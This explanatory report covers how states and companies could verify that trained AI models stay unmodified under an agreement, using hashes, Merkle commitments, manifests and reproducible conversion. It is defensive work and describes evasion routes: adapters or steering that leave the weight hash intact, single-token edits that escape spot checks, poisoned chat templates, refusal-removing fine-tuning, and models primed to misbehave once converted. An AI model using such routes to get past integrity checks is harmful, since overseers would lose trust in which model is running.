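# Verifying that AI models have not been modified in breach of an agreement

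## What it means to verify that a model has not been changed

Verifying that an AI model has not been modified means giving one party good evidence, without relying on anyone's word, that another party has left the model as it was or changed it only in ways both agreed to. States or companies need such evidence when they make a deal about trained AI models and have reason to doubt each other. *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* (Reuel, Bucknall et al., 2025) defines verification more broadly, as the ability of developers or outsiders to check claims about an AI system's development, behaviour, capabilities and safety. It also warns that many of the tools it lists are hypothetical, and it does not claim that anyone can build them.

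### Weights, training and fingerprints

An AI model like those behind today's chatbots consists of code and a very large collection of numbers called weights, or parameters. The code specifies a fixed sequence of arithmetic, and the weights are the numbers used in it. A computer converts a user's text into numbers, multiplies and adds them with the weights through many layers, and produces a score for each possible next piece of text. Running a model to get answers is called inference, and it does not change the weights.

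Training changes a model's weights. A training program feeds text through the model, measures the error in its predictions, and shifts each weight slightly in the direction that would have reduced the error. It repeats this many times and saves the weights at intervals. Each saved set is called a checkpoint. Fine-tuning is further training of an already trained model, usually on far less data than the original training. It can give a model a new skill or remove its tendency to refuse dangerous requests, and the resulting file usually has the same size and format as the original.

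A model with 70 billion weights, each stored as a 16-bit (two-byte) number, takes up 140 gigabytes, which fits on an ordinary portable drive. Two such files can be compared number by number, but this is clumsy and requires someone to hold both. A hash, a short fingerprint that a standard program computes from a file, avoids this. SHA-256, a common method, produces a 256-bit fingerprint whether the file is a one-line note or the whole model. Changing even one of the model's 1.12 trillion bits changes the fingerprint, and nobody knows a practical way to construct a second file with the same fingerprint.

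If two hashes differ, though, they show only that the files differ. A harmless conversion to another number format changes the hash, and so does a month of training on how to break into computer networks. When the parties write the rule, they have to decide which differences should count as a breach.

### Three claims that sound like one

"The model has not been changed" can mean any of the following:

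- Identity: the model running on this computer is the approved one.
- Permitted change: every change that the developer made to the approved model was one that the rules allow.
- No altered copy: no changed version of the approved model exists anywhere.

The identity claim is that the numbers in the computer's memory match the approved ones. Hashing the file on the disk is not enough to check this, because a cheat could present the right file for hashing and load a different one into the chips. The verifier therefore also has to confirm that the numbers used in the computation are the ones that were hashed. The check can still be completed, because it covers one definite set of numbers.

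When an agreement permits some changes, a verifier has to check how the weights were changed. Suppose that an agreement allows updates that repair security flaws and forbids all others. The developer hands over fingerprints of the old and new weights. The fingerprints would differ whether the update was a lawful repair or forbidden training, so they cannot show which it was. The full weights would not settle the question either, because subtracting one set from the other gives 70 billion numbers that do not show which data produced them. A verifier can test the new model's behaviour, but to establish how the weights changed it needs a record of the data, code, settings and checkpoints, and a way to confirm that the recorded process leads from the old weights to the new ones.

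Proving that no altered copy exists would require searching every place that could store 140 gigabytes. Testing the original, however well, would not help, because copying leaves it unchanged. If an engineer copies the file on Monday and fine-tunes the copy in another building on Tuesday, the original will still give the same fingerprint on Wednesday. Support for the claim must come from other evidence, such as who had access to the weights and which computers could have trained them, and this evidence can only make a hidden copy less likely.

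Either of these claims can be true while the other is false. A company can serve the approved model to every customer and keep an altered copy for itself. It can also have no altered copy but run an entirely different model that nobody approved.

People who work on verification tend to pick claims that they can test. Amodo, a hardware engineering firm that builds verification equipment (and so has an interest in demand for it), gives three examples in *AI Verification is needed for the US & China*. The first, that the model on a given set of computers is a specific model that has passed certain safety evaluations, is an identity claim. The second, that training follows agreed code and data, is about permitted change. The third, that "this compute" is doing only inference and no training, bears on altered copies but doesn't cover computers that nobody has declared.

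### Why anyone would want such a rule

The simplest reason to verify that a model has not been changed is that safety test results are evidence about the particular weights tested. If the developer fine-tunes the model the next day, the results may not carry over. A licence that depends on passing a test therefore gives little assurance unless somebody can establish that the model in use is the one that passed. *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification*, a working draft by Cankaya from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a research non-profit, includes sample rules that rival states might adopt. One would require developers to get each AI system onto an approved list before deploying it, even for purely internal use. Another would require them to lodge a cryptographic commitment to every checkpoint with at least one independent body. A commitment is a published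 value, typically built from a hash, that ties the developer to particular data without revealing them.

The other reason is that a party can break a pause in development by training a model it already has. If several states agree to stop developing more capable models for two years but keep using their existing ones, any of them could secretly train an approved model further. Its rivals know this, so they have a motive to do the same. *AI Verification* (Harack, 2026) argues that industry-wide safety rules likewise need robust evidence of compliance, because otherwise a company can gain an edge by quietly breaking them.

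Developers find flaws in models after release, and fixing some of them requires more training. A rule that forbids all changes to the weights would keep dangerous weaknesses in place, which is a good reason to allow some updates, even though checking them is harder than checking that nothing has changed. Verifying that a model is unchanged also does not guarantee that it is used as agreed, since its owner can put the same weights to a forbidden use.

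### Prover, verifier and the covert adversary

Researchers who study verification borrow two roles from cryptography. The prover holds the model and the computers, and must show that it is complying with the agreement. The verifier checks the prover's claims. In an agreement between two states, each would play both roles, because each has its own models and wants to check the other's.

The prover's secrets include the model's weights, the training data, the code and customers' conversations. Cankaya assumes a worst case in which a government and all its domestic companies conspire to break the rules undetected, while the government and companies on the other side conspire to steal whatever the inspection exposes. Harack points out that the verifier may have secrets too. A test of whether a model can help with biological weapons may contain dangerous knowledge, and a prover that has seen the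 test in detail can train a model to pass it while defeating its purpose.

Because of this mutual secrecy, the prover cannot simply hand everything over. Harack thinks that software can replace much human inspection. Both sides would read the checking code, which would then run on the private data and release only the result. He reports that OpenMined (a non-profit), the UK's AI Security Institute and Anthropic have demonstrated an exchange of this kind on data from more than one organisation. This is encouraging for commercial models, but Harack acknowledges that the hardware methods on which such exchanges rely were not built to withstand a great power that tries hard to get round them.

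How good does the checking have to be? If the verifier had to make every possible act of cheating physically impossible, the task would probably be hopeless. Cankaya argues for a weaker standard, the covert adversary, which he takes from the cryptographers Aumann and Lindell. A covert adversary will cheat only if it expects to get away with it. Write *p* for the chance of detection, *C* for the cost of getting caught and *G* for the expected gain from cheating. Cheating does not pay when

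*p* × *C* > *G*

If a state would lose ten times as much from being caught as it hopes to gain by cheating, any chance of detection above 10% should deter it. Random checks can achieve a much higher chance of detection at little expense. For example, if a forbidden use of the computers takes 3,000 separate jobs and the verifier examines one job in a thousand, picked at random, the chance that it examines at least one of the 3,000 is 1 − 0.999^3000, or about 95%.

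The arithmetic generously assumes that examining a job reveals any cheating, and that the forbidden jobs are in the pool the verifier draws from. Jobs run on a secret computer would be outside that pool. Also, because *p* cannot exceed one, even certain detection will not deter cheating if *G* is larger than *C*. This hardly matters when the gain is an ordinary commercial advantage. But Harack raises the possibility, whose likelihood he calls unknown, that superintelligence would give the state controlling it a permanent military advantage. A government that believed this might accept any penalty its rivals could impose, particularly if it expected them to find out too late.

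Cankaya adds a difficulty about *C*. A fingerprint may fail to match because somebody cheated, because a cosmic ray flipped a bit, or because the checking software mishandled an unusual case, and the mismatch looks the same each time. If the prover can plausibly blame a malfunction, it suffers less from being caught and the deterrent weakens. But false alarms will soon wreck the agreement if the verifier treats every fault as a violation. He proposes measuring the ordinary error rate in advance and agreeing on a procedure for investigating anomalies, with more disclosure at each stage, until the parties can attribute the anomaly to error or to malice. He also concedes that a state could rehearse an attack on a replica of the monitoring system and use it only once it works reliably, which would make failed attempts on the real system rarer than the simple model implies.

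### Where actual agreements stand

Between July and early December 2026, governments and AI companies produced a public request, a dialogue, an accord and several promises. As published or reported, none of them restricts changes to a model's weights.

On 28 July, in the letter "Pacing the Frontier", leading figures from the major AI developers asked the US government to support work on tools for deliberately pacing automated AI development. Amodo considers verification technology part of what such pacing would need. The letter does not commit anyone to a limit.

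In late September the United States and China announced a dialogue on AI, which Washington calls the "Super Intelligence Dialogue". ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes closely matching statements from the two governments, which say they will exchange views on risks and benefits and set up a channel for communicating about incidents. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent later said he also expected them to share good practice in testing advanced models before release, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). Shared testing methods might one day help to define an approved model, but neither government has yet committed to approving, registering or freezing any model.

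President Trump and the leaders of Google, Meta, Nvidia, Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI then signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence on 29 September. Business Standard's *US AI accord* describes four layers of oversight: controls inside the company, an internal team to check that they work, an independent external auditor or evaluator, and a committee of the board. The accord is voluntary and sets up no common auditor or single testing method. Its clauses, reproduced in The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026), commit companies to monitor their models' capabilities and alignment "during training and deployment", which implies that training will continue. The external auditor is the closest any of these documents comes to a verifier, but it assesses whether a company's controls work as intended, and the accord provides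 no registered set of weights to compare with the running model.

On 3 December, officials met the signatories to set deadlines. The companies are to hire the external auditor by 31 December 2026 and have minimum internal standards in place by 31 January 2027 (CNA, *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday*, 2026).

After Trump met President Xi in Shenzhen in November, Bessent said the two leaders had also agreed to keep humans involved in any military decision that uses AI (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). This rule covers only how AI is used, so a state could retrain a model repeatedly without breaking it. During the same visit, Trump told the Asia-Pacific summit that he opposed any global regulation that would control or restrain AI, according to a Ukrainian-language report, Interfax-Ukraine's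 *Трамп на саміті АТЕС виступив проти глобального регулювання ШІ*. A separate pact among the United States and eight partners is about protecting AI technologies and supply networks from risks involving China, if EconoTimes' *United States Joins Eight Partners in AI Safeguard Accord* (2026) relays the *Financial Times* correctly.

So far, limits on training itself have come only as proposals and as one company's own decision. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), an essay by Anthropic's chief executive, sets out principles for US legislation, including "speed limits" meant to prevent AI systems from fully taking over the work of improving AI. Anthropic has also put off pre-training its next model until at least January, according to *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails* (Lotz, 2026). Pre-training is the first and largest stage of making a new model, so delaying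 it does not limit further training of the models the company already has.

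## Deciding which changes the rule covers

The parties are worried about what the model will do, and a developer can change its behaviour in several ways without changing the stored weights. The natural way to write the rule, which is to forbid any difference in those weights, therefore fits their concern badly.

### Ways to alter a model's behaviour

| Method | What the developer does | Do the approved weights change? |
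|---|---|---|
| Full fine-tuning | Continues training, which updates every weight | Yes |
| Adapter | Trains a small set of extra weights and loads it with the model | No, unless the developer adds it into the main weights |
| Merging | Combines the weights of several models, for example by averaging them | Yes, without any training |
| Pruning | Removes weights that contribute little, so that the model runs more cheaply | Yes |
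| Conversion to a smaller number format | Rounds each 16-bit number to 8 or 4 bits | Yes, throughout the file |
| Activation steering | Adds chosen numbers to the model's intermediate results as it runs | No |
| System prompt | Puts standing instructions ahead of each user's text | No |
| Tools and stored memory | Lets the model call other programs or reread notes from earlier sessions | No |
| Distillation | Trains a different model to imitate the first one's answers | No, the imitator has weights of its own |

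*From Tokens To Agents* (2026), a researcher's guide to language models, describes methods like adapters as the practical standard for changing an existing model, because updating its billions of weights is expensive. Developers can train many adapters on different data and swap them in when needed.

They also show how little the place of storage matters. Suppose that one layer of the model multiplies its input *x* by a matrix of weights *W*. An adapter adds a second product, *ABx*, where *A* and *B* are two much smaller matrices. But

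*Wx* + *ABx* = (*W* + *AB*)*x*

so, rounding aside, the model gives the same answers whether the developer keeps *A* and *B* in a separate file or adds their product into *W*. The fingerprint of the main file changes only in the latter case. Activation steering works similarly. Adding a fixed list of numbers to a layer's output has the same effect as giving that layer some extra weights, and the list can sit in the program code, where nobody hashing the weights would look.

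A very small addition can change how a model behaves. In *Neologism Learning as a Parameter-Efficient Alternative to Fine-Tuning for Model Steering* (2025), researchers trained only the 4,096 numbers that represent one invented word and left every original weight unchanged. When a user included that word in a request, the model answered in the trained style, such as with a short answer. Under the same training setup, the invented words worked better than adapters with about 3.4 million numbers.

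A rule that "the weights may not change" permits an adapter that removes a model's refusals, but forbids converting the weights to 8-bit numbers, which a company might do to halve the memory the model needs. A better rule would cover the weights, their number format, the code and anything else the computer loads to run the model, such as an adapter. A converted or pruned version could then get its own approval after a test that it still behaves acceptably, since rounding the weights sometimes damages a model.

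System prompts, tools and memory are harder to freeze because they vary with every customer and every conversation, so it seems more sensible to treat them as uses of the model. The one exception concerns the filters that developers often attach to block harmful requests or answers. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) points out that anyone who holds the model can trivially disable these filters, so if a model passed its safety test with one attached, the filter belongs in the definition of the approved model.

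Distillation, which trains a new model on the original's answers, falls outside even this wider definition because it leaves the original unchanged. The parties would need a separate rule for it and some way to trace the resulting models.

### A freeze, or a list of approved versions

Once the parties have defined the model, they can forbid all changes, allow only versions on a list, cap the amount of change, or regulate how developers make changes. They also have to decide where the rule applies. In *Verification for International AI Governance*, Harack, Trager and colleagues distinguish a rule that covers only fine-tuning done on particular hardware from a rule that a given model is never modified in breach of the agreement, on any hardware. The second rule is much more demanding. Harack and colleagues think it probably requires control over every copy, either by keeping copies in a few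 secured places or by building models that resist fine-tuning, though such resistance might also stop users from repairing dangerous faults.

A complete freeze requires the least from the verifier, who needs only the approved fingerprint and evidence that the running model matches it. The verifier doesn't need to know about the training data or why the developer wants a change. But under a freeze, a developer that finds a dangerous flaw can only add a filter, rewrite the system prompt or withdraw the model.

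Reverting to an older version may not be possible either, because under a freeze with a single registered model there is no older version to return to. Casper and colleagues recall that OpenAI reverted its April 2025 update of GPT-4o in response to outside evaluators' findings that it was excessively flattering and encouraged self-harm.

A list of approved versions lets the developer return to any earlier one without asking. The verifier's routine check is almost the same, but compares the running model with several fingerprints instead of one. Harack and colleagues describe a minimal declaration that contains the model's fingerprint and the identities of the machines that will run it. This might be enough for a rule that only models shown to comply may be used. They also consider banning unknown models from checked hardware, but worry that this may be impractical because so many people use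 openly released models.

If the rule allows only versions on an approved list, the difficult work is examining each new version and deciding whether it is acceptable. If that takes six weeks, it delays urgent repairs by six weeks. The list could include provisional entries that expire unless the full examination confirms them, but a developer could then use any emergency to introduce an unacceptable change.

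Removing a version from the list works only if the developer still controls the copies. OpenAI could withdraw a version of GPT-4o because it ran the model on its own service, but it cannot recall gpt-oss-120b, whose weights it published. According to Casper and colleagues, people were downloading gpt-oss-120b over 3 million times a month.

### Why compute limits overlook fine-tuning

The parties could instead allow small updates and forbid large ones. Much of the existing work on AI agreements measures training by its compute, the number of arithmetic operations that it takes. The usual rule of thumb is

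operations = 6 × parameters × tokens

where a token is a piece of text, often a short word. For each token, each weight takes part in one multiplication and one addition when the model makes its prediction, and in about twice as many operations when the training program works out how to correct the error.

Now take the model with 70 billion weights. Suppose its developer trained it on 15 trillion tokens and later fine-tunes it on 10 million, roughly a hundred novels' worth of text:

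- Original training: 6 × (70 × 10^9) × (15 × 10^12) = 6.3 × 10^24 operations
- Fine-tuning: 6 × (70 × 10^9) × (10 × 10^6) = 4.2 × 10^18 operations

The original training took 1.5 million times as much compute. An H100, a common Nvidia AI chip, can perform about 10^15 operations a second, and at 40% of that speed the fine-tuning amounts to about three hours of one chip's work. (The weights alone are too big for one H100's memory, so in practice several chips would share the job and finish sooner.)

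The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) has drafted a treaty to prevent the premature creation of superintelligence. According to MIRI's *Summary* (2026), it would require monitoring of training runs above 10^22 operations, prohibit any above 10^24, and set a separate ceiling of 10^23 for post-training, the further training that follows the main run. The example run would have to be about 2,400 times larger to require monitoring and about 24,000 times larger to be prohibited. MIRI's *Considerations for setting the FLOP thresholds in our example international AI agreement* defends the thresholds as conservative, given algorithmic progress and uncertainty about how much compute dangerous capabilities need. They may well be conservative for the treaty's purpose, but the treaty was not designed to freeze existing models.

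The European Union's thresholds are even further from the example run. The EU's AI Act puts duties on the "provider" of a general-purpose model. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, someone who modifies another company's model becomes a provider only by using more than one-third of the original training compute. For the example model, that is 2.1 × 10^24 operations, or fine-tuning on 5 trillion tokens. If the modifier cannot find out or estimate the original compute, the threshold is a third of 10^25 operations for models that pose systemic risk and a third of 10^23 for others, according to the law firm Freshfields. Even the lower of these is about 8,000 times the compute used in the example run.

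The Commission intended most fine-tuning to fall below the threshold. Its guidelines, which are not legally binding, also exempt the original developer from it. According to Orrick's *Guidelines on the Scope of the Obligation for GPAI Models* (2025), the developer's own later fine-tuning is part of the same model's lifecycle and never creates a new model. A company could therefore retrain a model for months, and it would still count as the same model under the guidelines. This rule would be useless as a definition of "unmodified", though it may be a reasonable way to allocate paperwork.

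Research on verification has also mostly focused on large computing jobs. In *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) study activities that occupy thousands of high-end chips for several months. They deliberately leave out small jobs, partly because checking those would mean intruding on much smaller computers. A thousand chips running for two months supply about 1.4 million chip-hours, compared with three for the fine-tuning example. In *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, Scher and Thiergart (2024) concentrate on large initial training runs, but acknowledge that states may later need to focus on post-training or on the use of models.

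A compute threshold low enough to catch the fine-tuning run would also catch ordinary use, unless the verifier could tell training from answering. Running a model takes about 2 × parameters × tokens floating-point operations, so producing 30 million tokens of answers takes as much compute as the fine-tuning run. A busy commercial service produces more than that every day.

With a compute limit, the verifier only needs to know how much work the chips have done and does not have to examine the data or weights. The limit will usually allow urgent repairs without delay, but it will also allow developers to remove all of a model's safeguards.

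### Why size limits do not work much better

If compute is the wrong measure, the parties could perhaps limit how much of the model changes. Low-rank adaptation (LoRA), the usual adapter method, keeps a matrix *W* with *d* rows and *k* columns fixed and trains two thin matrices, *A* (*d* × *r*) and *B* (*r* × *k*), where *r* is the adapter's rank. This adds *r* × (*d* + *k*) trainable numbers for each *W*.

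Let the example model have 80 layers and a width of 8,192. Each layer contains four attention matrices, which the model uses to relate each token to the ones before it. The query and output matrices measure 8,192 by 8,192. The key and value matrices measure 8,192 by 1,024, because the model uses a memory-saving design called grouped-query attention. A rank-16 adapter on all four then has, in each layer:

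- Query and output: 2 × 16 × (8,192 + 8,192) = 524,288 numbers
- Key and value: 2 × 16 × (8,192 + 1,024) = 294,912 numbers

The adapter has 819,200 parameters per layer, or about 65.5 million across 80 layers. Stored as 16-bit numbers, it takes up 131 MB, under 0.1% of the model's 140 GB.

The size of a change depends on whether the developer keeps the adapter separate or adds it into the main weights. Adding it can alter every entry of the attention matrices, which is about 12 billion weights or 17% of the model. A rule that no more than 1% of the weights may change would forbid the combined version and permit the separate one, though both give the same answers.

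The parties could fix this by counting trained numbers instead of altered ones. The more serious objection is that training very few numbers can greatly improve a model's performance. In *Learning to Reason in 13 Parameters*, Morris, Mireshghallah and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, an openly released model with 7.6 billion weights, on GSM8K, a collection of school-level maths problems. They used an adapter that follows a fixed recipe to expand a few trained numbers into changes across the whole model. With reinforcement learning, in which the model tries out answers and training reinforces the correct ones, 13 trained numbers occupying 26 bytes raised its score from 76% to 91%, and 120 numbers raised it to 95%. Supervised training, in which the model learns to copy worked examples, was much less efficient and reached 83% with 13 numbers.

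The size of the gain depends on the model's starting score. In the paper's experiments with harder training problems, Morris and colleagues use another team's baseline, which puts the model at 88.2% on GSM8K before this training and leaves little room for improvement. But training 13 numbers still raised the average score on six maths tests from 40.3% to 50.1%. That was about two-thirds of the gain from training all 7.6 billion, which raised the average to 55.2%.

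It is unclear how far this carries over to other abilities, because the evidence covers only maths and Llama models responded less than Qwen, whose earlier training may have included similar problems. Morris and colleagues suggest that the knowledge was already in the model and that training mainly changed its style, for instance by encouraging longer answers. A verifier should still worry about small changes, because a small change of style matters when a model has dangerous knowledge but declines to use it. Morris and colleagues also found that larger models needed fewer trained numbers to get close to the full gain, so a fixed limit on the size of a change would probably become less effective as models grow.

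Another experiment supports this. In *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning* (2026), researchers trained a chosen fraction of the weights of Gemma3-27b, a Google model. Training 5% of them made the model express emotional distress, a tendency it was already known to have, about as strongly as training all of them did. Teaching it unrelated habits, such as answering English questions in Greek or mentioning birds in nearly every sentence, required training at least 25%. A Qwen model likewise needed far fewer trained weights to learn to pretend to run code, which it was already prone to do, than to learn to lash out angrily. This evidence covers only two models and a few behaviours, but if the pattern holds, limits on the size of a change are weakest against behaviours the model is already inclined towards.

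A smaller update can have worse side effects than a larger one. Narrow fine-tuning sometimes causes emergent misalignment, bad behaviour that spreads well beyond the subject of the training. In *Transplanting, inverting, and preventing a misalignment persona* (2026), researchers trained Qwen2.5 models on insecure code with adapters of rank 1, 8, 32 and 64. In the 32-billion-parameter model, broad misalignment fell steadily towards zero as the rank rose, while insecure code became more common. The smaller models did not show this effect. The researchers suggest that a larger adapter has room to learn the narrow skill by itself, whereas a smaller one shifts the model's general character. A cap on adapter size could therefore, in some cases, push developers towards the version with the worse side effects.

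Repairs are often small too. *DataRx* (2026) reports that a small number of safety examples can effectively offset the safety lost when a model is fine-tuned for another task. In *Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods* (2026), researchers made models misbehave with rank-32 adapters, merged each adapter into its model, and then tried to undo the harm with a new adapter. They used the same rank and training settings both times, and each run needed only a single GPU. A verifier who could see only the size and compute of those updates could not tell the damage from the attempted repair. To apply the limit, the verifier would also need the old and new weights or a trusted measurement of the difference, so it would see more than under a freeze without learning all it wanted to know.

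### Rules on the process of updating

A repair differs from an attack mostly in its data and purpose, and a rule on the process tries to address these. It might require developers to start from an approved version, train only on data from an agreed set, and test the result before using it. The document to be checked, which Harack and colleagues call a training plan, contains the data, algorithm, settings and starting weights in enough detail for somebody else to reproduce the model with only small discrepancies. Under a scheme they call greenlighting, the training computers stay locked until the plan has passed inspection in a facility that both sides have verified. The developer then receives a licence to unlock them for that plan.

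This form of rule exposes the most information, because the verifier, or software it trusts, has to examine the training data and code. Small violations are also hard to detect. Baker and colleagues note that their methods could verify a rule that covers 90% of a leading model's training data, but not necessarily one that covers all of it, because a party could break the stricter rule with very little compute. Ten million forbidden tokens among 15 trillion are less than one part in a million, and a random sample would probably miss them.

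Even if the verifier read the whole plan, that would not be enough, because narrow data can have broad effects. In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) varied the learning schedule of one narrow fine-tuning run. They found no schedule that taught the task equally well and led to better behaviour outside it, so a rule about schedules would not have prevented the harm. They could, however, use the original model's internal activity on particular questions to predict how well aligned the fine-tuned model would be on those questions. That might one day help a verifier choose its tests, but the verifier would still have to test the finished model.

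How quickly a developer can deploy an urgent fix depends on when the inspection happens. If the verifier must approve the plan beforehand, the developer has to wait. If the developer may retrain first and hand over the records afterwards, it can deploy the fix the same day, but it could also complete a forbidden run before anyone catches it, a risk that Harack and colleagues note for late checks in general. Whether to accept that risk depends on what a party could gain before the inspection. The other side could probably tolerate a week of a forbidden coding assistant being in use, but perhaps not a week of a model that can break into its networks.

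The best arrangement is probably a list of approved versions, with a process rule to decide what gets onto it. Routine checks then only require comparing fingerprints, and the parties carry out the more intrusive examination of data and code only when a developer wants to add a version. For emergencies, they could agree beforehand on a narrow class of repairs, with known data and a known starting version, that a developer may deploy at once and list provisionally. If the repaired version later fails inspection, the developer goes back to the last version that passed.

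## Registering the approved weights

Each entry on a list of approved versions has to bind the prover to one exact model without revealing its weights. The simplest entry would be the SHA-256 hash of the 140 GB file, which might be enough for a basic freeze. But with a single hash, the prover cannot show that one piece of the file is genuine without producing all of it. A rival that suspects the secret model is really an openly released one could also confirm this by hashing the open model and comparing the two hashes, though it could not guess all 1.12 trillion bits from scratch. A tree of hashes, combined with random numbers, solves both problems.

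### Building the commitment

Cryptographers call the structure a Merkle tree. The prover builds it as follows:

1. It splits the file into blocks. With 1 MB blocks, the example model gives 140,000 of them, each holding 500,000 weights.
2. It generates a random 32-byte value for each block and hashes the block and the value together. This produces 140,000 hashes of 32 bytes each.
3. It hashes neighbouring hashes together in pairs, which leaves 70,000, then 35,000, and so on. When a level has an odd number, the program adds a filler, as Gan and Ghodsi explain in *Sentry* (2025). After 18 rounds a single hash remains, the root.
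4. It signs the root and gives it to the verifier.

If the verifier later asks about block 90,001, the prover hands over the block, its random value and the neighbouring hash at each of the 18 levels. The verifier hashes the block with its random value, combines the result with the first neighbour, hashes again, and repeats this with each remaining neighbour. If the last result equals the registered root, the block belongs to the registered file. The 18 hashes take up 18 × 32 = 576 bytes. The verifier sees the block's 500,000 weights, so the prover will want to limit such requests.

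The root serves as the prover's commitment. *Cryptographic Data Exchange for Nuclear Warheads* (2025), which applies the same construction to arms control, says a secure commitment has two properties, called binding and hiding. The random values provide the hiding, and they matter most for pieces that are short or predictable, such as a one-page settings file or a block of zeros. One random value for the whole tree would not be enough, because proving that one block belongs to the tree reveals the hashes of others.

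Two hostile states may not trust the same hash function, since each could fear that the other knows a secret weakness in it. The warhead paper proposes combining a function chosen by each side so that the result is secure if either function is. In the simplest version, the prover registers two roots, one from each function, and a substitute file would have to match both.

A signature is a number that only the holder of a private key can compute and that anyone with the matching public key can check. The prover therefore can't later deny that it registered this root, but somebody at the company could still sign a second model. *Taming the Wild West of ML*, from the open-source signing project Sigstore, describes software that records every signature in a public log, so that a rogue insider cannot quietly release a model in the company's name. Parties to an agreement could keep a similar log,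 with a copy on each side.

### Why spot checks are not enough

With a tree in place, the verifier could save effort by checking a few random blocks, which works very well against ordinary fine-tuning. Full fine-tuning changes weights throughout the file, so almost any block would reveal it. Merging the rank-16 adapter from the previous section into the main weights can change all the attention matrices, which fill about 24,000 of the 140,000 blocks. A random sample of 25 blocks would include at least one of these about 99% of the time.

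Small edits are another matter. If a cheat alters *m* blocks out of *N* and the verifier checks *k* of them at random, the chance of detection is at most

*k* × *m* / *N*

a standard bound that Liu and Tsai (2026) apply to models in *What You Sign Is Not What You Run*. For three altered blocks and a sample of 1,000, that is 2.1%. For a single altered block, the verifier would have to check 133,000 blocks to have a 95% chance of finding it, which is nearly the whole file.

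An edit this small can still change what a model does. Liu and Tsai altered only the numbers that represent one token in a small model with 1.5 billion weights, which then completed "the opposite of hot is" with "hot". This worked on two of the three prompts they tried. In the example model, one token's numbers take up 8,192 × 2 bytes, or about 16 KB, and would normally be inside a single block.

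So the verifier needs a hash of the full file, which doesn't take long to compute. Spoczynski and Melara (2025), in *Scalable GPU-Based Integrity Verification for Large Machine Learning Models*, put the time for a 100 GB model at several minutes on an ordinary processor. Gan and Ghodsi moved the hashing onto the GPU, the kind of chip that runs the model, and made it up to 269 times faster for a model with 1.6 billion weights. The prover's own machine can compute the hash, provided the verifier can tell that it hashed the file actually in use, which is the purpose of attestation.

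After an update, both sides can compare the old and new trees to see which parts of the model changed without reading any weights, as long as the prover keeps the old random values for unchanged blocks. A developer that claims to have retrained only the last ten layers could show that the other seventy are unchanged.

When a verifier has to sample, neither side should control the choice. The *Demonstrative Verification Report* (2025), from the United Nations' disarmament research institute (UNIDIR), proposes using publicly available random numbers to choose which missile silos a state must show to be empty. A verifier could use the same numbers to choose which blocks to check, or which of a company's registered models to inspect.

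### What else the register must contain

A root over the weights alone would not cover most of the ways to alter a model's behaviour listed in the previous section. The usual solution is for the developer to sign a manifest, which lists every file with its hash. CoSAI's *Signing ML Artifacts* (2025), a paper from an industry coalition on AI security, recommends one manifest covering the weights, the configuration files and the tokenizer, the file that determines how text is split into tokens. A model matches the manifest only if every listed file matches.

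A chat template is a short file that arranges a conversation into the form the model expects, and an attacker can plant a harmful instruction in it without changing the weights. *Conjunctive Poisoning in AI Supply-Chain Applications* (2026) finds that signing the entire bundle and checking it when the model runs completely prevents the paper's own template attack. It also finds that open model hubs rarely do this, because their users treat templates as freely editable files.

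For an agreement, the manifest should contain at least:

- the root for the weights, along with their number format
- the code that runs the model, including any filters that were active during the safety test
- each adapter, with the root of the model it belongs to, because the same adapter can behave differently on another model
- the system prompt and the tools that the model had during the test

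The last entry records prompts and tools because a test result holds only for the conditions of the test. A model that was harmless without internet access may cause harm with it. The entry does not prohibit later changes to prompts and tools, which count as using the model rather than modifying it.

### Tying a converted version to the original

Converting the example model to 4 bits a weight shrinks it from 140 GB to about 35 GB and changes every hash. The developer could sign the smaller file too, but a signature only proves who made it. As Liu and Tsai point out, a cheating developer can produce a valid signature for an altered conversion. The verifier therefore has to repeat the conversion from the registered weights and check whether the result matches the developer's file.

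At present this usually fails. Liu and Tsai examined the 200 most-downloaded collections of converted models in a format called GGUF on the model-sharing site Hugging Face. Of the 198 that contained suitable files, none recorded enough for an outsider to repeat the conversion by following the record. This is partly the format's fault, since it has no field for the software environment. The researchers then tried to reproduce files from four collections whose publisher had released most of the ingredients. From the published descriptions alone, they could not reproduce any of the 4-bit files. They succeeded with seven of eight files, bit for bit, once they supplied two missing details:

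- the recipe, meaning which parts of the model get which number format
- a compiler setting that decides whether the processor rounds once or twice when it multiplies and adds

Some converters also use a calibration file, which records how strongly different weights affect the model's answers on sample text. Recomputing the file from the same text reproduced none of its 186 entries exactly, and using the new version changed 141 of the model's 335 blocks of weights. The manifest must therefore include a hash of the exact calibration file, as well as the recipe and the software environment.

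Liu and Tsai also tested whether the verifier could tolerate small differences. Legitimate conversions on different machines vary enough that a tolerant test could miss about two million small, scattered edits among 1.1 billion weights, and the one-token edit passed all of their statistical tests. Requiring exact reproduction is much safer and has almost no effect on quality. In their test, the compiler setting that made results match across different machines worsened the model's predictions by 0.06%, too little to distinguish from chance.

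Liu and Tsai's experiments covered conversion on ordinary processors and models of up to 14 billion weights. Methods that convert on GPUs may not be reproducible, and Liu and Tsai suggest that these may have to rely on attestation instead. Repeating the conversion also cannot reveal an attack in which a developer prepares the original model to behave well at full size and badly once converted, because the conversion itself is done correctly. The converted version should therefore go through the safety tests itself, even when its link to the original is beyond doubt.

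### Linking the registered model to the tested one

A hash identifies a file but doesn't show that anyone tested it. *Verifiable Training of AI Models* (Aguirre and Millet, 2024) describes a fraud in which an auditor correctly certifies one model and the company then deploys another. CoSAI warns that an insider could also tamper with a model earlier, between the end of training and publication, and recommends signing the model at both points.

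The most direct remedy is to hash and test the model in one controlled session. The operators load the model onto a computer that both sides have inspected, compute its root from the copy in memory, and run the tests on that copy. The computer then signs a record containing the root, the settings, a hash of the test questions, and the answers or a hash of them. Anyone who later finds the same root on a running model knows which results apply to it.

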